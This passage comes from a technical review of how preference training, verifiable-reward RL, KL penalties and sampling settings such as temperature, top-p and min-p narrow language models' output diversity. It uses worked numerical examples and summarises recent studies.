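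Converting the HelpSteer estimate of α to whole answers of 200 tokens gives about 0.003, so γ is 1.03 at β = 0.1 and 1.29 at β = 0.01. An exponent of 1.29 would noticeably narrow the output, since it is similar to sampling whole answers at a temperature of 0.78, but it is far too small to explain why an assistant tells the same coffee joke five times in a row.

The formula also uses π_ref for two things that need not be the same model. It is the reference policy in the penalty, and it is the measure of how typical a text seems to raters. Zhang and colleagues measured typicality with base models, but in RLHF the reference policy is usually the SFT checkpoint. If the two models differ, the optimum is

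π*(y) ∝ π_SFT(y) × π_base(y)^(α/β) × e^(r_true(y)/β)

and no single exponent describes the result. If SFT leaves the base model's favourites in place, typicality bias adds to their advantage. If SFT has changed the favourites, the bias can work in the opposite direction. Suppose SFT reversed the base model's proportions to 10:20:30:40 and α equals β. The optimum is then 20:30:30:20, which amounts to 3.92 effective answers, more than either model had. Whether typicality bias adds to the narrowing from SFT therefore depends on whether both favour the same answers.

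### Narrower than what?

The penalty has two parts, which pull in different directions:

−KL(π ‖ π_ref) = H(π) + Σ π(y) ln π_ref(y)

The entropy term H(π) rewards variety, and the other term rewards answers that are likely under the reference policy. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* uses this split to prove that the optimum gives some probability to every answer the reference policy can give. The proof is correct, but the protection it guarantees is tiny. In the 80/20 example, the minority answer keeps a probability of about one in a million, so a user would almost never see it.

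Xiao et al. and Slocum et al. ask whether the model's answers match the raters' preferences. By that standard, a model has lost variety if 80% of raters prefer an answer and it gives that answer 99.9999% of the time. But Xiao et al. also show that the loss is worse without any KL penalty, because the model would give the majority's answer every time even if raters were split 51/49.

The next table shows how often the optimal policy gives the majority's answer. In the first two cases the reference policy gives both answers equally often, and in the last it gives the majority's answer 1% of the time.

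| Weight of the penalty | 80/20 raters, even reference | 51/49 raters, even reference | 80/20 raters, reference at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| β = 0.01 | over 99.9999% | 98% | over 99.9999% |
| β = 0.1 | 99.9999% | 60% | 99.99% |
| β = 1 | 80% | 51% | 3.9% |
| β = 10 | 53% | 50% | 1.1% |

A stronger penalty always reduces the majority's advantage when the reference policy is even, so the exaggeration at β = 0.1 occurs because the penalty is weak. Slocum and colleagues trace the problem to the use of a single weight, β, for both parts of the penalty. Lowering β to let the model move away from the reference policy also lowers the reward for variety. Their proposed method, Soft Preference Learning, gives each part its own weight.

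Developers have a good reason to keep the part of the KL penalty that refers to the reference policy. When Xiao and colleagues trained a small model, OPT-1.3B, with an entropy bonus alone, it stopped producing readable text. The text's perplexity, a measure of how surprising it is, was 2,344, compared with about 7 under the standard penalty. Most strings of tokens are nonsense, and an entropy bonus rewards variety among nonsense strings as much as among good answers.

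The last case in the table shows a distortion that the penalty does cause. In that case, 80% of raters prefer one answer, but at β = 1 the model gives it only 3.9% of the time because the reference policy rarely gave it. In the extreme form of this distortion, the reference policy practically never gives an answer, so the trained model doesn't either, whatever raters think of it. Xiao and colleagues call this "preference collapse".

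Xiao and colleagues looked for such imbalances by sampling pairs of answers from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. The reference model often gave one answer nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were more even. This is limited evidence of lost viewpoints, because the probability of an exact text shrinks with every token, so a long answer can be thousands of times less likely than a short one that makes the same point. The researchers suspect that length explains much of the imbalance.

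In that last case, variety is greatest at about β = 0.30, where the raters' preference and the reference policy's bias cancel out and the model gives each answer half the time. A weaker penalty shifts the model toward the answer most raters prefer, and a stronger one shifts it back toward the answer the reference policy gives most often. The penalty can therefore protect only the variety that the reference policy still has. If SFT has already narrowed the model's output, a strong penalty in the next stage helps keep it narrow.

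In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) use a more demanding standard, which requires the model to give every good answer a substantial probability. They point out that small differences in reward become exponential differences in probability. At β = 0.001, a reward advantage of 0.01 multiplies an answer's odds by about 22,000. Good answers that earn equal rewards keep the proportions they had in the reference policy, so lowering β does not make a rare good answer more likely relative to a common one with the same reward. Their argument concerns the combination of reward, reference policy and a small β, so their title overstates the role of the KL penalty. They note that an entropy bonus also leads to exponential differences.

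Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) take the opposing view in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that maximising the average reward drives the collapse and that the KL penalty "merely opposes this pressure". They compare training with and without a penalty on the same reward, which corresponds to comparing the first row of the table with the rows below it. They are right about that comparison, and nothing in the formulas of Xiao, Slocum or GX-Chen and their colleagues contradicts them.

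Controlled experiments also link a weaker KL penalty to less varied output. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) used questions about everyday decisions, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open. Each question had two reasonable answers that reflected opposing cultural values. They trained models to favour one side and tested them on new questions, including some about work and family, which they had left out of training. The favoured side became more dominant with more training steps and with a weaker penalty. (Their β is the inverse of the usual weight, so a larger β means a weaker penalty.) The models also became harder to steer towards the other side.

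The preference labels in the main runs all favoured the same side, so these experiments can't show whether a model would represent divided raters fairly. The main measure was also fairly coarse. It recorded only which of the two answers had the higher probability, so a model that gave one side a 51% probability would get the same score on a question as a model that gave it 99%.

### How verifiable rewards narrow a model

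In RLVR, every correct answer earns the same reward, so there is no majority preference among raters to amplify. Suppose a maths problem has two correct methods. The model uses one in 30% of attempts and the other in 20%, and the remaining 50% of attempts are wrong. With a KL penalty, the optimal policy multiplies the probability of both correct methods by the same factor. At β = 0.1 and a reward of 1 for a correct answer, the only variety lost is among wrong answers, which almost disappear. The two correct methods keep their original ratio and now make up about 60% and 40% of attempts.

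Without a KL penalty, the objective no longer determines how often the model uses each method, because always using the first earns the same maximum reward as alternating between them. The ratio then depends on the course of training.

Sinha and colleagues derived an equation for that course in a simplified setting, where each outcome has its own adjustable score and training follows the exact gradient:

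d/dt ln(pᵢ / pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

Here pᵢ is the probability of outcome i, and aᵢ is its advantage, or its reward minus the current average. Both correct methods earn the same reward and so have the same advantage, but the equation multiplies it by the method's current probability, so the more common method gains faster. In the example, as errors fall from 50% to 1%, the ratio between the correct methods moves from 60:40 to 83:17. When errors reach 0.1%, it is 93:7.

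Sinha and colleagues call this collapse inevitable. With equal rewards, the collapse becomes very slow, because the advantage of a correct answer shrinks towards zero as errors disappear. A KL penalty of any size would make 60:40 the optimum again, though a weak one might take a very long time to restore it. Language models also differ from this simplified setting because their answers share weights, so training on one solution changes the probability of similar ones.

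They nevertheless found this kind of narrowing in their experiments. In one, they trained a policy on a small grid with four equally rewarding regions. They used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common RLVR algorithm that compares several attempts at the same prompt. The policy put most of its probability on one region, even with an entropy bonus.

Sampling adds to the effect because RLVR can reinforce only the solutions that appear among the model's attempts. If the model uses a correct method 1% of the time, that method will be absent from about 92% of groups of eight attempts. When training raises the probability of the methods that did appear, the absent method tends to become less likely.

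Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, measured how long this continues after accuracy stops improving. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on competition maths problems for 20 passes through the data (epochs), with eight attempts per problem. After epoch 5, success on the training problems rose from 69% to 77%, while accuracy on held-out problems stayed at about 72%. Over the run, the share of training that went to problems the model already solved in at least seven of eight attempts grew from 16% to 64%.

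They also tracked Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. On average across two harder benchmarks, Pass@1 rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% between epochs 5 and 20, while Pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The extra training therefore made a correct answer less likely for a user who can check 256 attempts, with almost no gain for one who asks once.

Chen and colleagues explain the fall with the formula for Pass@k, which is 1 − (1 − p)^k for a problem the model solves with probability p. If p is 1/8, Pass@256 is almost exactly 1, so once a problem has produced one success in eight attempts, further training on it can hardly raise Pass@256. That training can still concentrate probability on the most common solutions. When they trained only on problems with no successes in eight attempts, Pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Ordinary training also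 made some previously unsolved problems solvable, but more problems went from solvable to unsolved.

Pass@256 measures variety only indirectly. It falls when a model stops using an unusual method that was the only one to solve a hard problem, but it doesn't count how many correct methods remain for the other problems. Chen and colleagues also left the KL penalty out of their simplified analysis, so their results don't show how much variety a penalty would have preserved. That question matters for pipelines such as Olmo 3's, which has no KL penalty at this stage.

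### The optimum and the model that training produces

The formulas so far mostly describe where training would end with unlimited time and a model flexible enough to represent any distribution. Real training can stop before that point, or lose variety that the optimum would keep.

Slocum and colleagues' models are much more varied than their two-answer example might suggest. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with DPO at β = 0.1 and sampled 128 solutions to each maths problem. Only 30% to 40% of the solutions repeated earlier ones. Xiao and colleagues observe that stopping training early reduces the bias towards the answers that are most likely at the optimum, although it doesn't change the optimum itself.

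A model can also lose more variety than the optimum requires, and some researchers attribute this to the direction of the KL divergence. Reverse KL, KL(π ‖ π_ref), averages over the trained model's answers, while forward KL, KL(π_ref ‖ π), averages over the reference policy's answers. If the reference policy gives two answers equally often and the model drops one, reverse KL is only ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while forward KL is infinite. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) accordingly describes reverse KL as mode-seeking and forward KL as mode-covering. In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) criticise standard RLVR for relying on reverse KL, and *Beyond Mode Collapse* attributes GRPO's tendency to settle on the first good solution it finds to reverse KL.

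GX-Chen and colleagues object that the direction of the divergence does not determine how varied the optimum is. A flexible enough model can match π* exactly, which makes the divergence from π* zero in both directions, so minimizing reverse KL does not require a narrower output when π* is broad. They also show that replacing the penalty with forward KL changes the optimum but does not guarantee a varied one.

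The direction of the KL divergence can still matter before training reaches the optimum. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) tested a model that could represent every category in its target distribution. Within a few gradient steps, reverse KL could move probability to only some of those categories. This result is consistent with GX-Chen and colleagues' objection, which concerns the end of training. A developer who stops after a fixed number of steps may get the narrower distribution even though the optimum is broad.

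The way the penalty is implemented can also change what it does. Developers cannot compute the KL divergence over all possible answers, so they estimate it from samples. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compares two common estimators, each of which can go either into the reward or directly into the training loss. Only one of the four combinations gives the correct gradient on average. Another, which puts the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities into the loss, has an average gradient of zero, so on average it does not pull the model back towards the reference policy, whatever the value of β.

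GRPO usually puts the other estimator into the loss. Shah and colleagues show that the resulting gradient is that of forward KL, computed one token at a time, rather than that of the intended reverse KL objective. The narrowing in GRPO runs that use this version is therefore hard to attribute to a reverse KL penalty. It also means two papers can report the same β while applying penalties that affect variety differently.

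## How much more variety do cautious sampling settings remove?

Training determines the probability of each next token, but the developer chooses how to pick a token from those probabilities. Most of the common methods favour tokens that were already likely, so they can narrow a model's answers further. Could a looser setting also undo the narrowing from training?

### How each setting changes the next token

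Suppose again that a single token determines whether the answer is A, B, C or D, and that the model gives those tokens probabilities of 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10.

Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, so the model gives answer A every time. *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of decoding methods, notes that greedy decoding is still widely used, for instance in Google's report on its Gemini models.

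At a temperature of T = 0.7, the power 1/T is 1.43, which raises token A's probability from 40% to 46% and lowers token D's from 10% to 6%. Every token keeps some probability.

Nucleus (top-p) sampling, by contrast, deletes tokens. With p = 0.9, the probabilities of A, B and C already add up to 0.9, so the sampler drops D and divides its probability among the other three in proportion to their own. Top-k sampling is similar but keeps a fixed number of tokens, k.

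Min-p sampling sets its cut-off relative to the probability of the most likely token. With a min-p of 0.1, it keeps every token that is at least a tenth as likely as the top one. Here the cut-off is 0.04, so it keeps all four. With a min-p of 0.3, the cut-off would be 0.12, which would remove D.

| Setting | A | B | C | D | Effective number of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1.0, nothing deleted | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 3.60 |
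| Greedy | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.00 |
| T = 0.7 | 46% | 31% | 17% | 6% | 3.31 |
| T = 1.4 | 36% | 29% | 22% | 13% | 3.77 |
| T = 1.0, top-p 0.9 | 44% | 33% | 22% | 0% | 2.89 |
| T = 1.0, top-p 0.7 | 57% | 43% | 0% | 0% | 1.98 |
| T = 1.0, min-p 0.1 | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 3.60 |
| T = 0.6, then top-p 0.95 | 52% | 32% | 16% | 0% | 2.72 |

Temperature alone is a poor guide to how cautious a setting is. The recommended setting for Olmo 3's base model is T = 1.0 with top-p 0.7. In this example, it leaves less variety than the T = 0.6 with top-p 0.95 that Karouzos and colleagues used for their comparisons.

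### Tempering tokens is not tempering answers

The sharpening exponent γ in the formulas for preference training applies to the probability of a whole answer, while sampling temperature applies to one token at a time. The two are equivalent when a single token decides the answer, but they can have opposite effects on longer answers.

Suppose a model has two possible opening words. One has a probability of 0.4 and leads to a single answer. The other has a probability of 0.6 and leads to ten equally likely answers, so each of those has a probability of 0.06.

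| Temperature | Share of the single answer | Effective number of answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 40% | 7.80 |
| 0.5 on each token | 31% | 9.13 |
| 0.5 on whole answers | 82% | 2.46 |
| 2.0 on each token | 45% | 7.07 |
| 2.0 on whole answers | 21% | 10.36 |

Suppose a model can open with one of two words. The first has probability 0.4 and leads to a single answer. The second has probability 0.6 and leads to ten answers, each with an overall probability of 0.06. Applying a temperature of 0.5 to whole answers strongly favours the single answer, because it is much more likely than any of the other ten. Applying the same temperature to each token favours the second word, because it is the more likely opening. In this example, lowering the token temperature increases variety and raising it reduces variety. The example is deliberately lopsided, and in practice variety usually rises with temperature.

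To sample from the whole-answer version one token at a time, a sampler would have to multiply each tempered token probability by a look-ahead term, the sum of the γ-th powers of the probabilities of every possible continuation. With γ = 2, this term is 1 for the opening with one continuation and 10 × 0.1² = 0.1 for the opening with ten. Ordinary temperature omits the term because computing it would mean considering all of those continuations. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (Ahmed and Singh, 2026) gives a similar decomposition.

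Slocum and colleagues point out that a whole-answer temperature keeps answers in their original order of probability, while token temperature may not. For example, greedy decoding, the limit of token temperature as T approaches zero, would choose the opening with probability 0.6 and finish with an answer that has a probability of 0.06, although another answer had 0.40. Their own method, Soft Preference Learning, sets a whole-answer temperature during training through the ratio of its two weights.

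### Why fluency suffers first

A higher temperature affects every token, including those where the model has only one sensible choice. Suppose the right token at such a point has a probability of 99.9%, and 10,000 unsuitable tokens share the remaining 0.1%.

| Temperature | Chance of an unsuitable token | Expected number in 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.0001% | 0.0002 |
| 1.0 | 0.1% | 0.2 |
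| 1.4 | 9% | 18 |
| 2.0 | 76% | 152 |

Raising the temperature from T = 1.0 to T = 1.4 multiplies the chance of a mistake at each of these tokens by about 90. At the token that decides between A, B, C and D, it raises the effective number of answers only from 3.60 to 3.77. Each unsuitable token is extremely unlikely, but there are thousands of them, and a higher temperature increases the probability of the least likely tokens by the largest factor.

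Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Diversity in Language Models*, prove a general version of this. They distinguish variety of any kind from coverage, the share of acceptable texts that a model can realistically produce. For texts of L tokens, they show that coverage is at most a constant times

s × e^(ZL/T)

where s is the share of all possible token strings that are acceptable and Z is the largest gap between the raw scores of any two tokens. As T rises, the exponential falls towards 1 and the limit falls towards a multiple of s, which is tiny. They estimated how few tokens are plausible at a typical step by counting those that make up 90% of a strong model's probability. The count was 0.03% of the vocabulary for programming problems and 3.9% for stories.

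Their experiments mostly fit the theory. On competitive programming problems, they measured quality as the success rate of a single attempt and coverage as the extra success from 100 attempts. They varied the temperature of several Llama 3.1 models from 0.2 to 2. Lowering the temperature always reduced coverage, and it improved quality in all but one case. Raising it added little or no coverage before coverage began to fall. Stories from smaller models followed the same pattern. An artificial multiplication task was the only one where raising the temperature clearly increased coverage before reducing it.

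Slocum and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with DPO and asked it for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close family member. In 100 stories, raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.4 increased the variety of names and relationships, but it also produced many strings that are not words. Both stories they print at T = 1.0 have a Dr. Amelia caring for her father. At T = 1.4, one story has a Dr. Amari and a sister with cancer, in slightly awkward English, and the other begins with Dr. Amelia again, then breaks down into invented words and fragments of computer code.

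Deleting unlikely tokens after applying the temperature limits this damage. In the example with 10,000 unsuitable tokens, top-p 0.9 removes all of them at T = 1.4. At T = 2.0 the right token has only 24% of the probability, so top-p 0.9 keeps thousands of unsuitable tokens, while a min-p of 0.1 still removes them all. Slocum and colleagues found the same ordering in their tests, where nearly all responses became nonsense at a temperature of 1.5 with no tokens deleted, 1.7 with top-p 0.9, 2.5 with only the 180 most likely tokens kept, and 4 with a min-p of 0.1.

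Real models' probabilities rarely separate good tokens from bad ones so neatly. In a calculation, a wrong digit can be likely enough to pass any of these cut-offs. In *Control the Temperature*, Troshin, Mohammed and colleagues (2025) found that high-temperature sampling harmed mathematical reasoning even with top-p or min-p, and traced the loss to wrong choices at sensitive positions. They trained a small classifier to predict those positions and used greedy decoding there, which gave a better balance between quality and variety.

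### Sampling tests on Qwen3-14B

In the March 2026 comparison of Qwen3-14B's base and assistant versions, Liu also varied the assistant's sampling settings, using the same 200 questions and grouping rule and again collecting ten answers per question.

| Model and setting | Single-cluster rate | Average groups per question |
|---|---|---|
| Base, T = 1.0 | 1.0% | 9.26 |
| Assistant, T = 1.0 | 28.5% | 3.58 |
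| Assistant, T = 1.0, top-p 0.95 | 30.0% | 3.55 |
| Assistant, T = 1.0, top-p 0.9 | 33.5% | 3.40 |
| Assistant, T = 0.7 | 30.0% | 2.96 |

The assistant gave a single group of answers to 57 questions at T = 1.0 and to 67 with top-p 0.9. That increase could be due to chance, since Liu's 95% interval for the top-p result runs from 27% to 40%. The share of questions with a single group understates the effect of a lower temperature. It hardly changed at T = 0.7, but the average number of groups fell by 0.62, or 17%. The difference between the base model and the assistant was 5.68 groups, about nine times as large as that drop.

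Liu concludes that no decoding strategy can undo the narrowing, but every alternative in this test was more cautious than the baseline. The only evidence on looser sampling comes from a smaller test, with 50 questions and five answers to each.

| Temperature | Single-cluster rate | Average groups per question |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 62% | 1.56 |
| 0.7 | 46% | 1.88 |
| 1.0 | 42% | 2.16 |
| 1.5 | 38% | 2.42 |

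Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.3 increased the number of questions whose answers all fell into a single cluster by ten, and raising it from 1.0 to 1.5 decreased the number by two. The 40% figure reported alongside these results in the paper's summary comes from a separate run on the full set of 790 questions, at T = 1.0 only. Liu is the sole author, and the 40-token cap on answers makes single clusters more common, so the direction of these results is more reliable than their size.

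Karouzos and colleagues' results for Olmo 3 also suggest that training matters much more than sampling. When they switched the base model from its recommended T = 1.0 and top-p 0.7 to T = 0.6 and top-p 0.95, its embedding diversity fell by 11%. The Think model's SFT stage reduced embedding diversity by 62% on average. The 11% doesn't isolate the effect of temperature, because the switch also relaxed top-p. The recommended setting already removes up to 30% of the probability at each step, so the drop from unrestricted sampling could be considerably larger.

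### Accuracy is less sensitive after post-training

Yang and colleagues tested how much sampling settings affect accuracy on the science and maths part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models. They had each model reason before it answered. Their default settings were a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.9, because this combination is common in benchmarking.

| Model | T = 0.6, top-p 0.9 | T = 0.6 | T = 1.0, top-p 0.9 | T = 1.0 | Relative drop |
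|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B, assistant | 78.5% | 77.6% | 77.5% | 75.9% | 3.3% |
| Llama-3-70B, base | 78.0% | 74.0% | 72.0% | 63.5% | 18.6% |
| Llama-8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | 66.3% | 65.7% | 62.7% | 59.7% | 10.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, assistant | 63.0% | 61.5% | 57.5% | 50.5% | 19.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 54.0% | 53.5% | 47.0% | 37.0% | 31.5% |

The last column compares the default with T = 1.0 and no deletion, the worst setting for every model. Yang and colleagues attribute the pattern to the low branching factor of post-trained models. If few plausible tokens remain, there are few for a sampling method to delete or a higher temperature to promote.

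At each size, the post-trained models lost less accuracy than the base model. Yang and colleagues say aligned models typically vary by less than 10%, but their table doesn't support this well. The 8-billion-parameter assistant lost almost 20%, slightly more than the 70-billion-parameter base model, so size seems to matter as well as post-training.

Developers choose cautious settings because they can improve accuracy. In the table, adding top-p 0.9 at T = 1.0 raised the small base model's accuracy from 37% to 47%.

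But stable accuracy doesn't show that sampling settings leave an assistant's variety unchanged, because a model that always uses one method would get the same score as one that alternates between three equally reliable methods. In Liu's test, T = 0.7 did reduce the assistant's variety. When a base model's accuracy drops at T = 1.0, part of the variety it gains consists of mistakes.

### What a higher temperature can recover

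Some studies find that raising the temperature increases variety. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reports that when models simulated survey respondents at low temperatures, their responses to several questions collapsed onto a single answer. Higher temperatures substantially reduced this problem but produced more invalid responses. In *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026), variety kept rising up to T = 2.0, but varying the language in which the model reasoned at T = 1.0 gave about as much variety as reasoning in English at T = 2.0.

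Raising the temperature helped less in *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026), which asked models for ratings. At T = 2.0, most models were incoherent. At T = 1.5, the open models wrote readable text but broke the required format so often that the researchers had to exclude more than 70% of the responses. Across temperatures that gave usable answers, the effective number of response categories changed by less than 0.5 for most models.

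Answer length may explain some of this disagreement. A survey answer can depend on one token, so a higher temperature can spread the choices with few opportunities for error. Slocum and colleagues describe temperature as effective for multiple-choice answers but damaging for longer text. Longer answers can still benefit when someone can check them. On hard school maths problems with 128 attempts, Soft Preference Learning beat the DPO model by 10% when the DPO model used ordinary sampling, but by only 4% when it used a higher temperature, so raising the temperature closed more than half of the gap.

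*One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026) derives the best possible mix of temperatures across attempts and finds only modest gains over a single temperature tuned to the number of attempts.

A higher temperature can also restore the amount of variety without restoring the original distribution. Suppose training has changed the four-answer model's proportions from 40:30:20:10 to 97:1:1:1, which leaves 1.18 effective answers. The number rises to 1.56 at T = 1.4 and to 2.23 at T = 2.0. Getting back to 3.60 takes a temperature of about 4.8, which gives proportions of 46:18:18:18. B was originally three times as common as D, but training made them equally likely, and they stay equal at any temperature. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in an OLMo model. At T ≈ 1.9, the model's output had about the same entropy as the training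 data, but more of the text fell outside the range of real continuations, and a separate language model assigned it a lower probability.

Sampling settings are much better at removing variety than at restoring it. If a model splits its probability 97:1:1:1 among four answers, top-p 0.9 leaves only the first. Removing that cut-off brings back the 1.18 effective answers that training left. Raising the temperature can add more variety, but it also causes more errors throughout the rest of the text.

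## Do the effects multiply, add up or run out?

The formulas for preference training and sampling each turn one set of answer probabilities into another, so they can be applied in sequence. In an idealised case, the combined formula predicts exactly how much variety several stages remove together. These predictions are derived from assumptions that real models meet only roughly.

### Combining training and temperature

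Preference training with typicality bias has the optimum π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1+α/β) e^(r_true(y)/β). A temperature T applied to whole answers raises each probability to the power 1/T, which divides both exponents by T:

π_final(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^((1+α/β)/T) e^(r_true(y)/(βT))

Among equally useful answers, only the first factor matters. If α is half of β, training produces an exponent of 1.5. Sampling at a temperature of 0.67 multiplies that by another 1.5, giving 2.25. A temperature of 1.5 would instead cancel the training exponent and restore equally useful answers to their proportions in the reference policy. But it would also divide the reward term by 1.5, making good answers less dominant over bad ones.

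The formula needs four assumptions:

- Preference training reaches its optimum.
- Raters' sense of typical text matches the reference policy's own probabilities.
- The temperature acts on whole answers, not on one token at a time.
- No sampling setting deletes answers.

Whether the effects multiply or add depends on what we assume raters find typical. Suppose SFT has already sharpened the base model with an exponent of 1.5, and α/β is 0.5. If raters' sense of typical text follows the SFT model's probabilities, the exponents multiply to 1.5 × (1 + 0.5) = 2.25. If it follows the base model's probabilities, which is how Zhang and colleagues measured it, the total is 1.5 + 0.5 = 2. In the four-answer example, an exponent of 2 leaves 2.94 effective answers, compared with 2.80 for an exponent of 2.25.

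The difference grows with repetition. Suppose a model goes through three rounds of preference training with α/β = 0.5, each starting from the last model. If typicality follows the newest model, the effects multiply, giving an exponent of 3.38 and 2.28 effective answers. If it follows the base model, they add, giving an exponent of 2.5 and 2.66 effective answers. Addition seems more plausible for typicality bias, since people's taste is unlikely to change with every checkpoint. Nik Khah and Bahreini found that even model judges' preference for predictable text hardly changed with training.

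### Repeating a round with the same reward

Developers sometimes repeat preference training or reinforcement learning with the latest model as the new reference policy. Each exact round multiplies an answer's probability by e^(r/β) before rescaling, so after K rounds

π_K(y) ∝ π_0(y) e^(K r(y)/β)

This is the optimum of a single round with β/K in place of β. Shu, Wei and colleagues (2026) state this as a theorem in *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR*, assuming that the reward stays the same and every round reaches its optimum. An answer with zero probability in the first model also stays at zero, however many rounds follow.

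In the earlier example where answer C earned 0.2 more reward than the others, ten rounds at β = 1 have the same effect as one round at β = 0.1, and fifty have the same effect as one at β = 0.02. The effective number of answers rises from 3.60 to 3.65 after two rounds, then falls to 2.69 after ten and 1.00 after fifty. A developer who compared each round only with the previous one would see a series of small changes.

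If every round kept the original model as its reference policy, repetition would change nothing, because the optimum would be the same each time. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) describes an update between these two cases. Its target is proportional to π_0^w π_t^(1−w) e^(A/β), where π_t is the latest model, w is the weight on the original one, and A is the reward minus its average. With a fixed reward, K exact rounds then multiply the reward term by

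1 + (1−w) + (1−w)² + … + (1−w)^(K−1)

which approaches 1/w. With w = 0.5, even unlimited rounds have no more effect than one round at β/2. The narrowing levels off because the original model keeps pulling the output back, even though there may still be plenty of variety to remove.

When the reward depends only on correctness, training with a KL penalty removes only wrong answers. If each round is optimized exactly, even repeated rounds don't change the relative probabilities of the correct methods.

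### Three stages of equal strength

We can extend the four-answer example to several stages, each with an exponent of 1.5, and assume that the exponents multiply. The 1.5 is illustrative and is larger than the 1.03 to 1.29 that the HelpSteer estimate of typicality bias implies for 200-token answers.

| Stages | Total exponent | A | B | C | D | Effective number of answers | Removed by the latest stage |
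|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 3.60 | |
| 1 | 1.50 | 47% | 31% | 17% | 6% | 3.26 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 56% | 29% | 12% | 2% | 2.80 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 3.38 | 67% | 26% | 6% | 0.6% | 2.28 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 5.06 | 79% | 18% | 2% | 0.07% | 1.81 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 7.59 | 89% | 10% | 0.5% | 0.002% | 1.43 | 0.38 |

Any one of these stages would remove 0.34 effective answers from the base model. Three together remove 1.32, more than the 1.02 expected if their effects simply added up, so the stages reinforce one another in this range. The effect then saturates. The fourth stage removes 0.47 and the fifth 0.38 because less variety remains to remove, although the later stages are just as strong.

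Entropy explains both patterns. As the exponent γ grows, entropy changes at the rate

dH / d ln γ = −Var(ln p)

where Var(ln p) is the variance of the answers' log-probabilities, weighted by how often the model gives each answer. The variance is zero when all answers are equally likely, since sharpening cannot break an exact tie. It is also zero when only one answer remains. Between those extremes, sharpening removes the most entropy when some answers are much more likely than others but the less likely ones still appear fairly often. In the example, the variance rises from 0.18 in the base model to 0.59 after four stages, and further sharpening eventually brings it back to zero.

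A late stage can remove much of the remaining variety even as the count of answers levels off. If variety is measured as the part of the effective number above 1, the first stage removes 13% of what remains, the third 29% and the fifth 47%. The fifth stage therefore removes nearly half of the remaining variety, although its absolute loss is smaller than the third's. The earlier calculation for the cumulative hypothesis assumed that each of five steps kept 80%, but the share kept under sharpening is not constant.

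### Cut-offs after sharpening

Top-p sampling interacts with training less smoothly. A top-p of 0.85 keeps answers A, B and C from the base model, because A and B together have only 70% of the probability. After two stages of sharpening, A and B have 86%, so the same setting also removes C.

| Model | Before top-p 0.85 | After top-p 0.85 | Answers left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 3.60 | 2.89 | 3 |
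| After two stages | 2.80 | 1.90 | 2 |
| After four stages | 1.81 | 1.62 | 2 |
| After five stages | 1.43 | 1.00 | 1 |

The cut-off removes 0.71 effective answers from the base model, 0.89 after two stages and 0.18 after four. After five stages, A alone exceeds 85%, so the cut-off deletes every other answer and the number removed rises again to 0.43. The same setting could therefore look important or negligible depending on which checkpoint is tested.

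Exponents give the same result in any order, but a cut-off that deletes answers before sharpening gives a different result from one that deletes them afterwards. Suppose a student model learns perfectly from base-model samples drawn with top-p 0.85, and two stages then sharpen the student. The student keeps three answers, with an effective number of 2.55. If the two stages come before top-p instead, two answers remain, with an effective number of 1.90.

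Real assistants often show saturation at the sampling step too. Yang and colleagues measured a low branching factor, meaning there are few plausible next tokens at each step, so cautious sampling settings have little variety left to remove.

### How a later stage can restore variety

Sharpening keeps the answers in their original order, but SFT on new examples can change it. Suppose three stages have left the four-answer model with proportions of 67:26:6:1, and a developer then fine-tunes it on examples that use all four answers equally. If the model moves halfway towards those examples, its proportions become 46:25:16:13 and the effective number of answers rises from 2.28 to 3.52. This may be how the Olmo 3 Instruct model recovered some of the variety that its Think predecessor had lost.

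The same reward can reduce variety in one model and restore it in another. At β = 0.1, an advantage of 0.2 for answer C reduces the base model's effective number of answers from 3.60 to 2.69. In the model that three stages have already narrowed, the same training raises the number from 2.28 to 2.87, because C had become rare and the reward makes it common again. A stage therefore has no fixed effect on variety that a developer could multiply by the effects of the other stages. In Olmo 3, the same reinforcement learning method slightly increased variety in Think and reduced it in Instruct. Karouzos and colleagues think the difference probably comes from how narrow each model was when the stage began.

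Changing a model's context can restore some variety without further training. When Yang and colleagues inserted unexpected text into an output, the branching factor rose again locally. Zhang and colleagues asked assistants for several replies rather than one, with a probability for each, and recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity in creative writing. The narrowing therefore depends partly on the prompt, since an assistant that nearly always gives the same joke when asked for one can still produce others when asked for a set.

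### Does fine-tuning keep the base model's favourites?

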